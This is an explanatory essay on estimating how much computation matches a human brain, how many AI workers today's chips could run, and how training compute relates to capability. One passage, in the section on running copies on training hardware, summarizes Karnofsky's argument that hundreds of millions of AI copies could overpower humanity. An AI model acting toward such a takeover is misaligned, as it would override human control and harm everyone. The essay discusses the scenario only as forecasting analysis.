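### Estimates from function, energy and communication

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), does this for vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognize roughly ten pictures per second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The network performs worse than a person, so the middle estimate multiplies this by 100, to 10^12. If the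 task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the two key guesses as "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The function of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is better understood, but the retina is less typical of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling that up to a whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

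Physics may set an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power could therefore perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, around 10^21 if each erased eight, and about 10^19 with current designs for multiplying numbers. But the brain may not compute in steps that resemble FLOP, and in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than these limits, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

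The last method estimates the brain's computing power from the communication between its neurons. AI Impacts treated each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network, because engineers also measure supercomputers in steps per second. It estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second for the brain. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, so a computer with the same ratio and the brain's communication would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single Nvidia V100 chip that suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

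Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Several methods give similar estimates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts' method starts from the same count of spikes and synapses as the first method, and the visual cortex method relies on enough unconstrained guesses to produce almost any estimate.

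Carlsmith's range also includes several older estimates, though not all of them were made to answer his question. Carlsmith gives Moravec's estimate for the whole brain as 10^14 calculations per second, while *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives it as 10^13. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same connections would give only 10^13 to 10^14, so the difference comes almost entirely from the assumed firing rates. Evidence from the brain's energy use favors Carlsmith's.

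In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons, through 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, to 10^43 for the random behavior of single molecules. An informal poll at a workshop on the subject favored a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. These figures are mostly higher than Carlsmith's, as expected, because copying a brain presumably takes more computation than doing its work by the most efficient method.

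### How many brains the world's chips could match

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so each H100-equivalent counts as one brain at Carlsmith's central figure. The table shows the result for 20 million H100-equivalents and a world population of 8.2 billion.

| FLOP/s per brain | H100s per brain | Number of brains | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 2 billion | 24% |
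| 10^15 | 1 | 20 million | 0.24% |
| 10^17 | 100 | 200,000 | 0.0024% |

The world's AI chips therefore match more brains than there are in India, about as many as in Sri Lanka, or about as many as in a medium-sized city, depending on the row. All three figures are for the same chips and fall within the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, so people can pick a row to argue that AI is close to parity with humanity or to ridicule the idea.

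The date of parity is less sensitive to the choice of brain estimate. If the stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would match the world's population around the middle of 2027 at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, in 2032 at 10^15 and in 2037 at 10^17. A 10,000-fold disagreement about the brain therefore changes the date by about ten years, or by more if growth slows, as it may well do. This helps explain why forecasters have been willing to use such rough estimates, but it doesn't make a count of brains at any one time more reliable.

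Even the middle row's estimate is high, because it uses peak speeds. Meta's chips reached 41% of their peak when training Llama 3, which would lower the estimate from 20 million brains to about 8 million. However, 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak, if Carlsmith is right that 8 bits are enough. Either correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

Memory could matter much more. Carlsmith deliberately assumes that a computer has enough of it, and warns that his figures do not show which actual machines could match a brain. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, a brain takes up 100 TB, the memory of 1,250 H100s. If every H100-equivalent had 80 GB of memory, as an H100 does, the world's chips would hold only 16,000 brains.

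Byrnes thinks counting synapses greatly overstates the memory needed, and estimates that an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information. He suggests that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that language models also contain, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities. Based on the size of such models, he estimates that this information would compress to around 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold ten times as much, 10^11 bits, or a little over 10 GB. A high-end gaming card can read that much from its memory about 100 times per second, so Byrnes thinks such a card could probably run a human-level AI. He later considered a figure of 100 GB, which would not fit on the card, but this did not much change his view.

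The argument assumes that the language models of 2022 already contained what the brain's language areas contain, and critics replied that this is the point in dispute. They added that a brain may need far more capacity than its knowledge would fill, because a large network can learn from fewer examples. Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, thinks memory requirements mean that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 chips instead of one. If Byrnes is right, memory hardly affects the middle row of the table, but if the synapse count is the right guide, memory is the tighter limit and that row is about a thousand times too high.

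### The cost of training a mind

A deeper problem is that the table compares the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to run an AI that may not exist yet. Someone has to create the AI first, which today means training it. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training to use is very different in people and machines. Raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B writing ten tokens per second nonstop would take about 150,000 years to use as much compute as its training did.

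An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s doesn't show how much computing power it would take to train a future AI, because that depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If it learned as efficiently as people do, anyone with the hardware to run it would have nearly enough to train it. But if it learned the way Llama did, the world could have enough chips to run millions of such AIs long before anyone had enough to train the first one.

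Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate directly how much compute it would take to train transformative AI in a 2020 report on when such AI would arrive. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used several "biological anchors", each a guess at the required compute based on something in nature.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), it comes to 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much, and the model could not do everything an adult can. So with the methods of 2024, a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough to match an adult, unless the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

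The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during the evolution of humans, most of them tiny worms. The figure usually quoted from Cotra's report is about 10^41 FLOP, though the blogger Scott Alexander gives 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The anchor is relevant only if AI developers have to search as blindly as evolution did.

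Between these extremes lie the neural-network anchors. They start with a network about as large as a brain, estimate how many examples it would need to learn from, and multiply by the cost of each example. That cost depends on how long the network has to work before it finds out whether it did well, which Cotra called the horizon. Take a network that uses 10^15 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each lasts a year, it takes about 3 × 10^35. (The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the length of the tasks can matter more than the size of the brain.)

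Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and progress in algorithms. The median arrival date for transformative AI was 2052, as Alexander reported in his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*. The estimated chance of arrival was 10% by 2031 and nearly 80% by 2100.

### Ranking brains and machines by training compute

Cannell went further in 2022. He argued that the intelligence of the best brains and AI systems is roughly proportional to the total computation they have spent on learning, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the time spent learning. He ranked 17 examples, including these:

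| System | Operations spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Anatomy gives the idea some support. The human brain looks like a larger version of other primate brains, with the same main parts. Evolution also had little time to add anything fundamentally new after humans split from other apes. Cannell therefore attributes human success to more neurons and a longer childhood, which eventually allowed humans to pass on knowledge through language.

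The ranking looks convincing over its whole range, because even a hundredfold error could not move the roundworm past the cat. But an error of that size would change the order at the bottom of the table, where the interesting comparisons are. For example, one participant in a discussion of Byrnes's estimates put learning in the human language areas at 10^21 to 10^22 operations, which would place them below GPT-3 instead of above it.

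Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would rank above the human brain. Cannell's rule allows for such cases because it covers only systems whose design and learning methods are flexible and efficient enough. He also expected human-level AI to need some new algorithms, which he thought would come easily once researchers had enough compute to test them. This position is reasonable, but it means that compute alone is not enough to rank systems. Someone must first judge whether a system's methods are good enough, which is much of what people want to know when they ask how intelligent it is.

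Comparisons with animals need similar adjustments. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human and may have more synapses in total. Cannell attributes the whale's lack of technology to a shorter learning period and to the open ocean offering little to learn from. This may be right, but the second explanation concerns the quality of the training data, not the amount of compute. Cannell's main forecast, that AI would become about as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032, doesn't depend on how the whale is ranked.

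### Equal compute with different methods

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejects all such comparisons. He asks the reader to imagine someone who notices that a brain uses about 20 watts and concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. This is obviously absurd, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP/s seems more sensible only because people know less about computation than about energy.

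Neurons are much slower than chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so anything a person perceives in an instant can take at most about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of steps at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate many slow processors by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse is not possible in general. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that, with enough understanding, people could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain does.

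The number of operations a human-level AI would need depends on what its builders know, and biology doesn't help us estimate it. Yudkowsky divides the problem of predicting human-level AI into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power appears on a graph.

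Cotra's model assumed that progress in algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that such a rate would have made algorithms about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI of 2021. He found that implausible because new methods often achieve things that no affordable amount of compute could have achieved before.

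Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to give a rough upper bound. If brute force would work to train a brain-sized network, someone will probably have done it or found a cheaper way by the time it is affordable. The bound holds even if the first human-level AI looks nothing like a brain. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense and objected that brute force might not work. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

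Cotra's view has held up better on that point. Alexander judges that AI improved mostly through more compute and fairly steady efficiency gains, without the revolution in methods that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Yudkowsky was closer on timing, since he thought AI would arrive well before 2050, and most forecasters now agree. An upper bound on the compute needed to create a mind is useful for forecasting, but it does not justify the count of brains, because it gives no reason to think that 20 million H100s can do the work of 20 million people today.

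### What the forecasts got wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from the early 2050s to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the date from 2053 to 2043. Both 2040 and 2043 now seem late to many forecasters, largely for reasons unrelated to brains.

Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the two models against data from Epoch AI. The models projected that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, these rates give a 600-fold and a 140,000-fold increase. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to rise about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

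Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on that goal directly. Later research suggested that progress would instead be faster, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

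With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs produces a date so close to current expectations. This counts somewhat in favor of the model's structure, but for now it is only agreement between forecasts.

The forecast's outcome is also no evidence for any particular estimate of the brain's computing power. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. When effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, even a hundredfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only about two years. The forecast could therefore have been right even with a badly wrong figure for the brain, and it was wrong for a different reason.

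Some newer forecasts start from tasks that AI systems can already do rather than from comparisons with the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group used time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models, to estimate the effective compute this would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, revisits forecasts for 2026 made on January 14. By February, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

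## Converting computing power into numbers of human workers

One way to compare AI hardware with people is to estimate how many tokens of text a fleet of chips could write and divide that by the number that counts as one person's work. The calculation uses the computing power needed to run real AI models, which is easier to estimate than the computing power of a brain. But the most uncertain number is how many tokens count as one person's work.

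### The formula

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so

workers = FLOP/s × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per worker)

Take chips with a combined peak of 10^21 FLOP/s, or about a million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, meaning 30% of that peak, they perform 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips write 1.5 billion tokens per second. If one worker is worth 10 tokens per second, that makes 150 million workers. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

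| Change to the example | Workers |
|---|---|
| None | 150 million |
| 5% utilization | 25 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 15 million |
| 100 tokens per second per worker | 15 million |
| 1.16 tokens per second per worker | 1.3 billion |

The rate of 1.16 tokens per second is an average typing speed. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the number of human-level AIs that could run at once, lists it as the lowest of several candidate rates. The highest, 13.33 tokens per second, is Tom Davidson's deliberately generous estimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks.

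Machines can also work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times the 40 hours of a full-time job, so 150 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as 630 million employees. *Counting AGIs* multiplies by three instead of 4.2 because it compares a 24-hour day with an eight-hour one and ignores weekends. Speed needs no separate correction, because a copy that writes 100 tokens per second already counts as ten workers at 10 tokens per second each.

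### Running copies on the training hardware

Several early estimates of the number of workers started from the computers that train a model, which can also run it afterwards. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, so the hardware could generate three times as many tokens as it trained on in the same period, whatever the model's size. Meta's chips could train Llama 3.1 405B on its 15.6 trillion tokens in 67 days. They could then generate about 8 million tokens per second, which equals the output of 800,000 workers producing 10 tokens per second each. This estimate is optimistic because memory usually prevents chips from generating text as efficiently as they train.

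Davidson made a similar calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware that performs 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With 500 billion parameters, the model would need 10^12 FLOP per token, so the hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. *Counting AGIs* repeats the calculation with other inputs and gets between 51,800 and 5.9 million copies of GPT-4. A factor of ten in that range comes from uncertainty about whether the model uses all its parameters for each token or only a tenth of them, and the rest comes from the choice of human rate.

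Karnofsky applied the idea to human-level AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, and that so many copies could overpower humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. The computing power used to train Llama could run only about 150,000 copies of it for a year. Karnofsky's number therefore requires an AI whose ratio of training compute to running compute is at least 2,000 times Llama's. Oddly, this means that the training hardware can run more copies of an AI that learns less efficiently.

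Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes millions of instances running on the hardware used to train the model, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software they use, may respond too slowly for them to keep up that pace.

### How many digital workers OpenAI could deploy

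Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates the number for a real company. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 44% of them running models rather than training them. At 5% to 30% utilization, the hardware running models could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

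Usage records suggested a similar total. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter for other companies' software that calls the model, OpenAI would have generated 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It then converted these tokens into workers in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of 80 million people. On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output was worth only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Taking both conversions into account, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.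 (Since it divides a full day of machine output by one human working day, multiplying by three for nights would count them twice.)

The number of tokens needed for a day's work contributes most to this uncertainty. It might be anywhere from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Utilization and the number of parameters each vary by a factor of six. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's total hardware, from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, spans less than a factor of two.

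If Epoch AI had used Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, the same hardware would have counted as only about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times smaller than the median, although the article says about 500 times. The model performs far less arithmetic per second of work than Carlsmith estimates a brain does, which could mean that the model is more efficient or that its work is worth less than the conversion assumes.

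A much lower estimate, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, comes from *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 post on a personal blog. The post assumes that each worker generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the price of a worker's tokens, which measures what customers buy rather than what the chips could produce. Together, the 6.8 million workers would generate about 13 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI thought OpenAI alone was generating more than that in 2025, so the post's figure is probably too low as an estimate of capacity.

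### Counting agents by memory

Epoch AI changed its method in 2026. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code.

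According to Epoch AI's research list *Economic impact of AI*, the conversion gives 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. Working nonstop, they would match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents, and they would match the working hours of 8 billion people.

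Li and Bye make clear that they compare hours, not output. Counting each session as one worker avoids choosing a number of tokens per worker. The exchange rate still matters for estimating how much work the agents would do, because a session may be much faster than a person or produce work that someone has to redo.

Engineers can at least measure the number of agents per chip directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. It reports the result per megawatt of electricity. A test like this could replace the formula's utilization and parameter count with one measured number, though only for the model tested and the kind of work recorded.

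There may not be enough demand for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. But current prices are a poor guide to prices in 2027. Epoch AI has found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, so developers could sell far more work for the same revenue.

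### Growth in research effort

Some forecasts depend more on how fast the number of AI workers grows than on how many there are at any one time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. The AI estimate combines a tenfold increase because models need less computation for the same work with a 2.5-fold increase because more chips are available to run them.

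On this basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This figure is a ratio of percentage growth rates. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 500 times a growth rate of 4.8%.

With growth this fast, the starting point has little effect on when AI catches up with people. If AI did 1% as much research as people do today, it would catch up in less than a year and a half, and if it did 0.01% as much, it would take less than three years. An error of a factor of 100 in the exchange rate between tokens and work would make a count of workers useless, but it would change the date when AI catches up by only about a year and a half.

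More recent data roughly supports both inputs. The total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The price of a given level of performance fell by 47% per quarter, which makes it about 13 times cheaper each year, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. The tenfold gain in efficiency applies only to a fixed level of ability. Developers use much of it to run larger models with longer reasoning, so the number of copies of the best model grows more slowly. The growth rate matters most after AI reaches parity with human researchers, because a 25-fold increase in AIs that can't do research produces no research.

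### What a token is worth

A fixed conversion rate assumes that a token represents the same amount of work whether an AI or a person produces it. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, if the human figure is estimated from thinking time. On the hour-long software tasks, it used between 3 and 33 times the human figure. *Counting AGIs* allows for such differences by multiplying the number of tokens a person would need by anything from 1 to 10,000, so an estimate of 150 million workers at one end of the range becomes 15,000 at the other.

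Agents make the exchange rate even less stable, because most of the tokens they process are repeats. The model rereads the whole conversation so far each time the agent acts. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, it produces or collects 100,000 tokens of new text but rereads 2.45 million. Counting all tokens processed would make the agent look about 25 times as productive as counting only the new text would.

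Agents can use many times more tokens than people or chatbots without doing proportionally more work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. Quartz (2026) describes a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code.

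A finished task is a better unit, because customers pay for results. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The comparison is fair if the results are equally good and the agent usually succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about twice as many tokens per success, and somebody also has to find the failures. That takes little effort for a program with good automatic tests, but checking a market analysis may take nearly as long as doing it. Quality is also a problem, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that none of six leading models met the standard it sets for employees when they did Epoch AI's own work.

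Some tasks are too hard for a model no matter how many tokens it uses. Epoch AI deliberately counted workers only for tasks that AI can already do, and warned that OpenAI could not take over 7 million people's jobs. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work in a project and people must do the rest. Even with an unlimited number of AI workers, the project can go at most five times as fast, because the human part takes as long as before.

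Epoch AI answers that the count will become more meaningful as AI takes over more tasks. The count may eventually be a lower bound on AI's economic effect, since AI will also do things that no person could. This is a sensible defense of the estimate as a forecast, but it depends on progress in capability that the worker count doesn't measure.

### Many slow workers or a few fast ones

Ten people working for one day may not be able to replace one person working for ten days, and the same goes for copies of a model. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) considers 1,000 future chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip serves as many copies as its memory can hold, the chips run 440,000 copies that each write 45 tokens per second. If the chips instead work in groups of ten, with each group serving only ten copies at a time, they run 1,000 copies that each write 1,350 tokens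 per second.

At 10 tokens per second per worker, the formula gives about 2 million workers for the slow copies and 135,000 for the fast ones. The fast copies produce fewer tokens in total because the chips reread the model's parameters from memory for every few tokens. But a fast copy would finish 30 times sooner on a long proof in which each step depends on the one before.

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the forecast, the leading company runs 300,000 AI researchers at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. The forecast's summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median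 dates were somewhat later.

By the formula, those copies are equivalent to about 7 million workers at the start of the year and 26 million at the end, less than a fourfold increase. Over the same months, AI's multiplier on the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000 in Dean's table. So almost all of the acceleration comes from the forecast's assumptions about the copies' ability rather than their number.

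### Work that waits for experiments

Adding researchers helps less if they have to wait for results. Dean expects that at the end of 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, because a larger share for the researchers would leave too little to test their ideas.

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that cannot fully replace each other. With equal weights, and with today's amounts set to 1, it is

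speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is for researchers to make up for missing compute. At ρ = −0.2 and with no additional chips, ten times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8 times, and a thousand times as many speed it up about tenfold. Even infinitely many researchers would speed it up only 32 times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar limit, about 30, for this value of ρ. At ρ = −1 the limit would be 2. A forecast of what millions of AI researchers could achieve therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

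Forethought replies that estimates of ρ from ordinary industries may not apply when one input becomes so abundant, and that better researchers could learn more from each experiment. Its model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the compute for experiments constant while AI labor grows, so it does not assume that progress rises in proportion to the number of workers.

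Economist Phil Trammell thinks such models leave out a limit on how many researchers a project can use at any given time, and that raising this limit takes research too. The models allow for diminishing returns, but they let progress become arbitrarily fast when compute and other inputs grow along with the number of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join, the project won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

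Copies of the same model may reach that limit sooner because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI agents can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training, and developers may learn to make them more varied than a human team. Trammell therefore thinks the limit could slow an explosion in AI progress, but doesn't predict that it will prevent one. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

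## How well training compute predicts capability

Counting AI workers doesn't measure how capable each one is. Many people use training compute to judge that, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. This tendency is strong among similar models from one developer but much weaker across models in general. In a study of 809 models, differences in training compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores.

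### Scaling laws

The early evidence concerned prediction error rather than ability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

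Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase parameters, data or compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With the best split between parameters and data, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Researchers call these trends scaling laws. They let developers train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

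Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this formula, where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error of a model that is too small, and the third is the extra error of one that has seen too little text. (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants fit the original data poorly, but their corrected formula has the same form.)

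The same amount of training compute can produce quite different results, depending on how developers divide it between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, both took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered about 67.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher.

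The example also shows that loss is hard to translate into ability. A loss of 1.94 instead of 1.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6% more probability, and nobody could have predicted from that a 7.5-point rise in its exam score. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very few tokens are answers to multiplication problems, so a model that learns to multiply hardly lowers its loss.

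Many tasks also have several steps that all have to go right. In a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like a sudden new ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many reported jumps of this kind turn into smooth curves when the test gives partial credit. This helps explain the jumps, but it is of little use to someone who needs the whole task done or wants to know in advance how much compute that will take.

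### Putting many tests on one scale

Comparing compute with ability across several years requires a score that stays useful for that long. Most benchmarks don't stay useful, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

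Each model has one number for its ability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty and another for its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. For example, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

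Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Two models scored on different tests are still comparable if other models have scores on both tests. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

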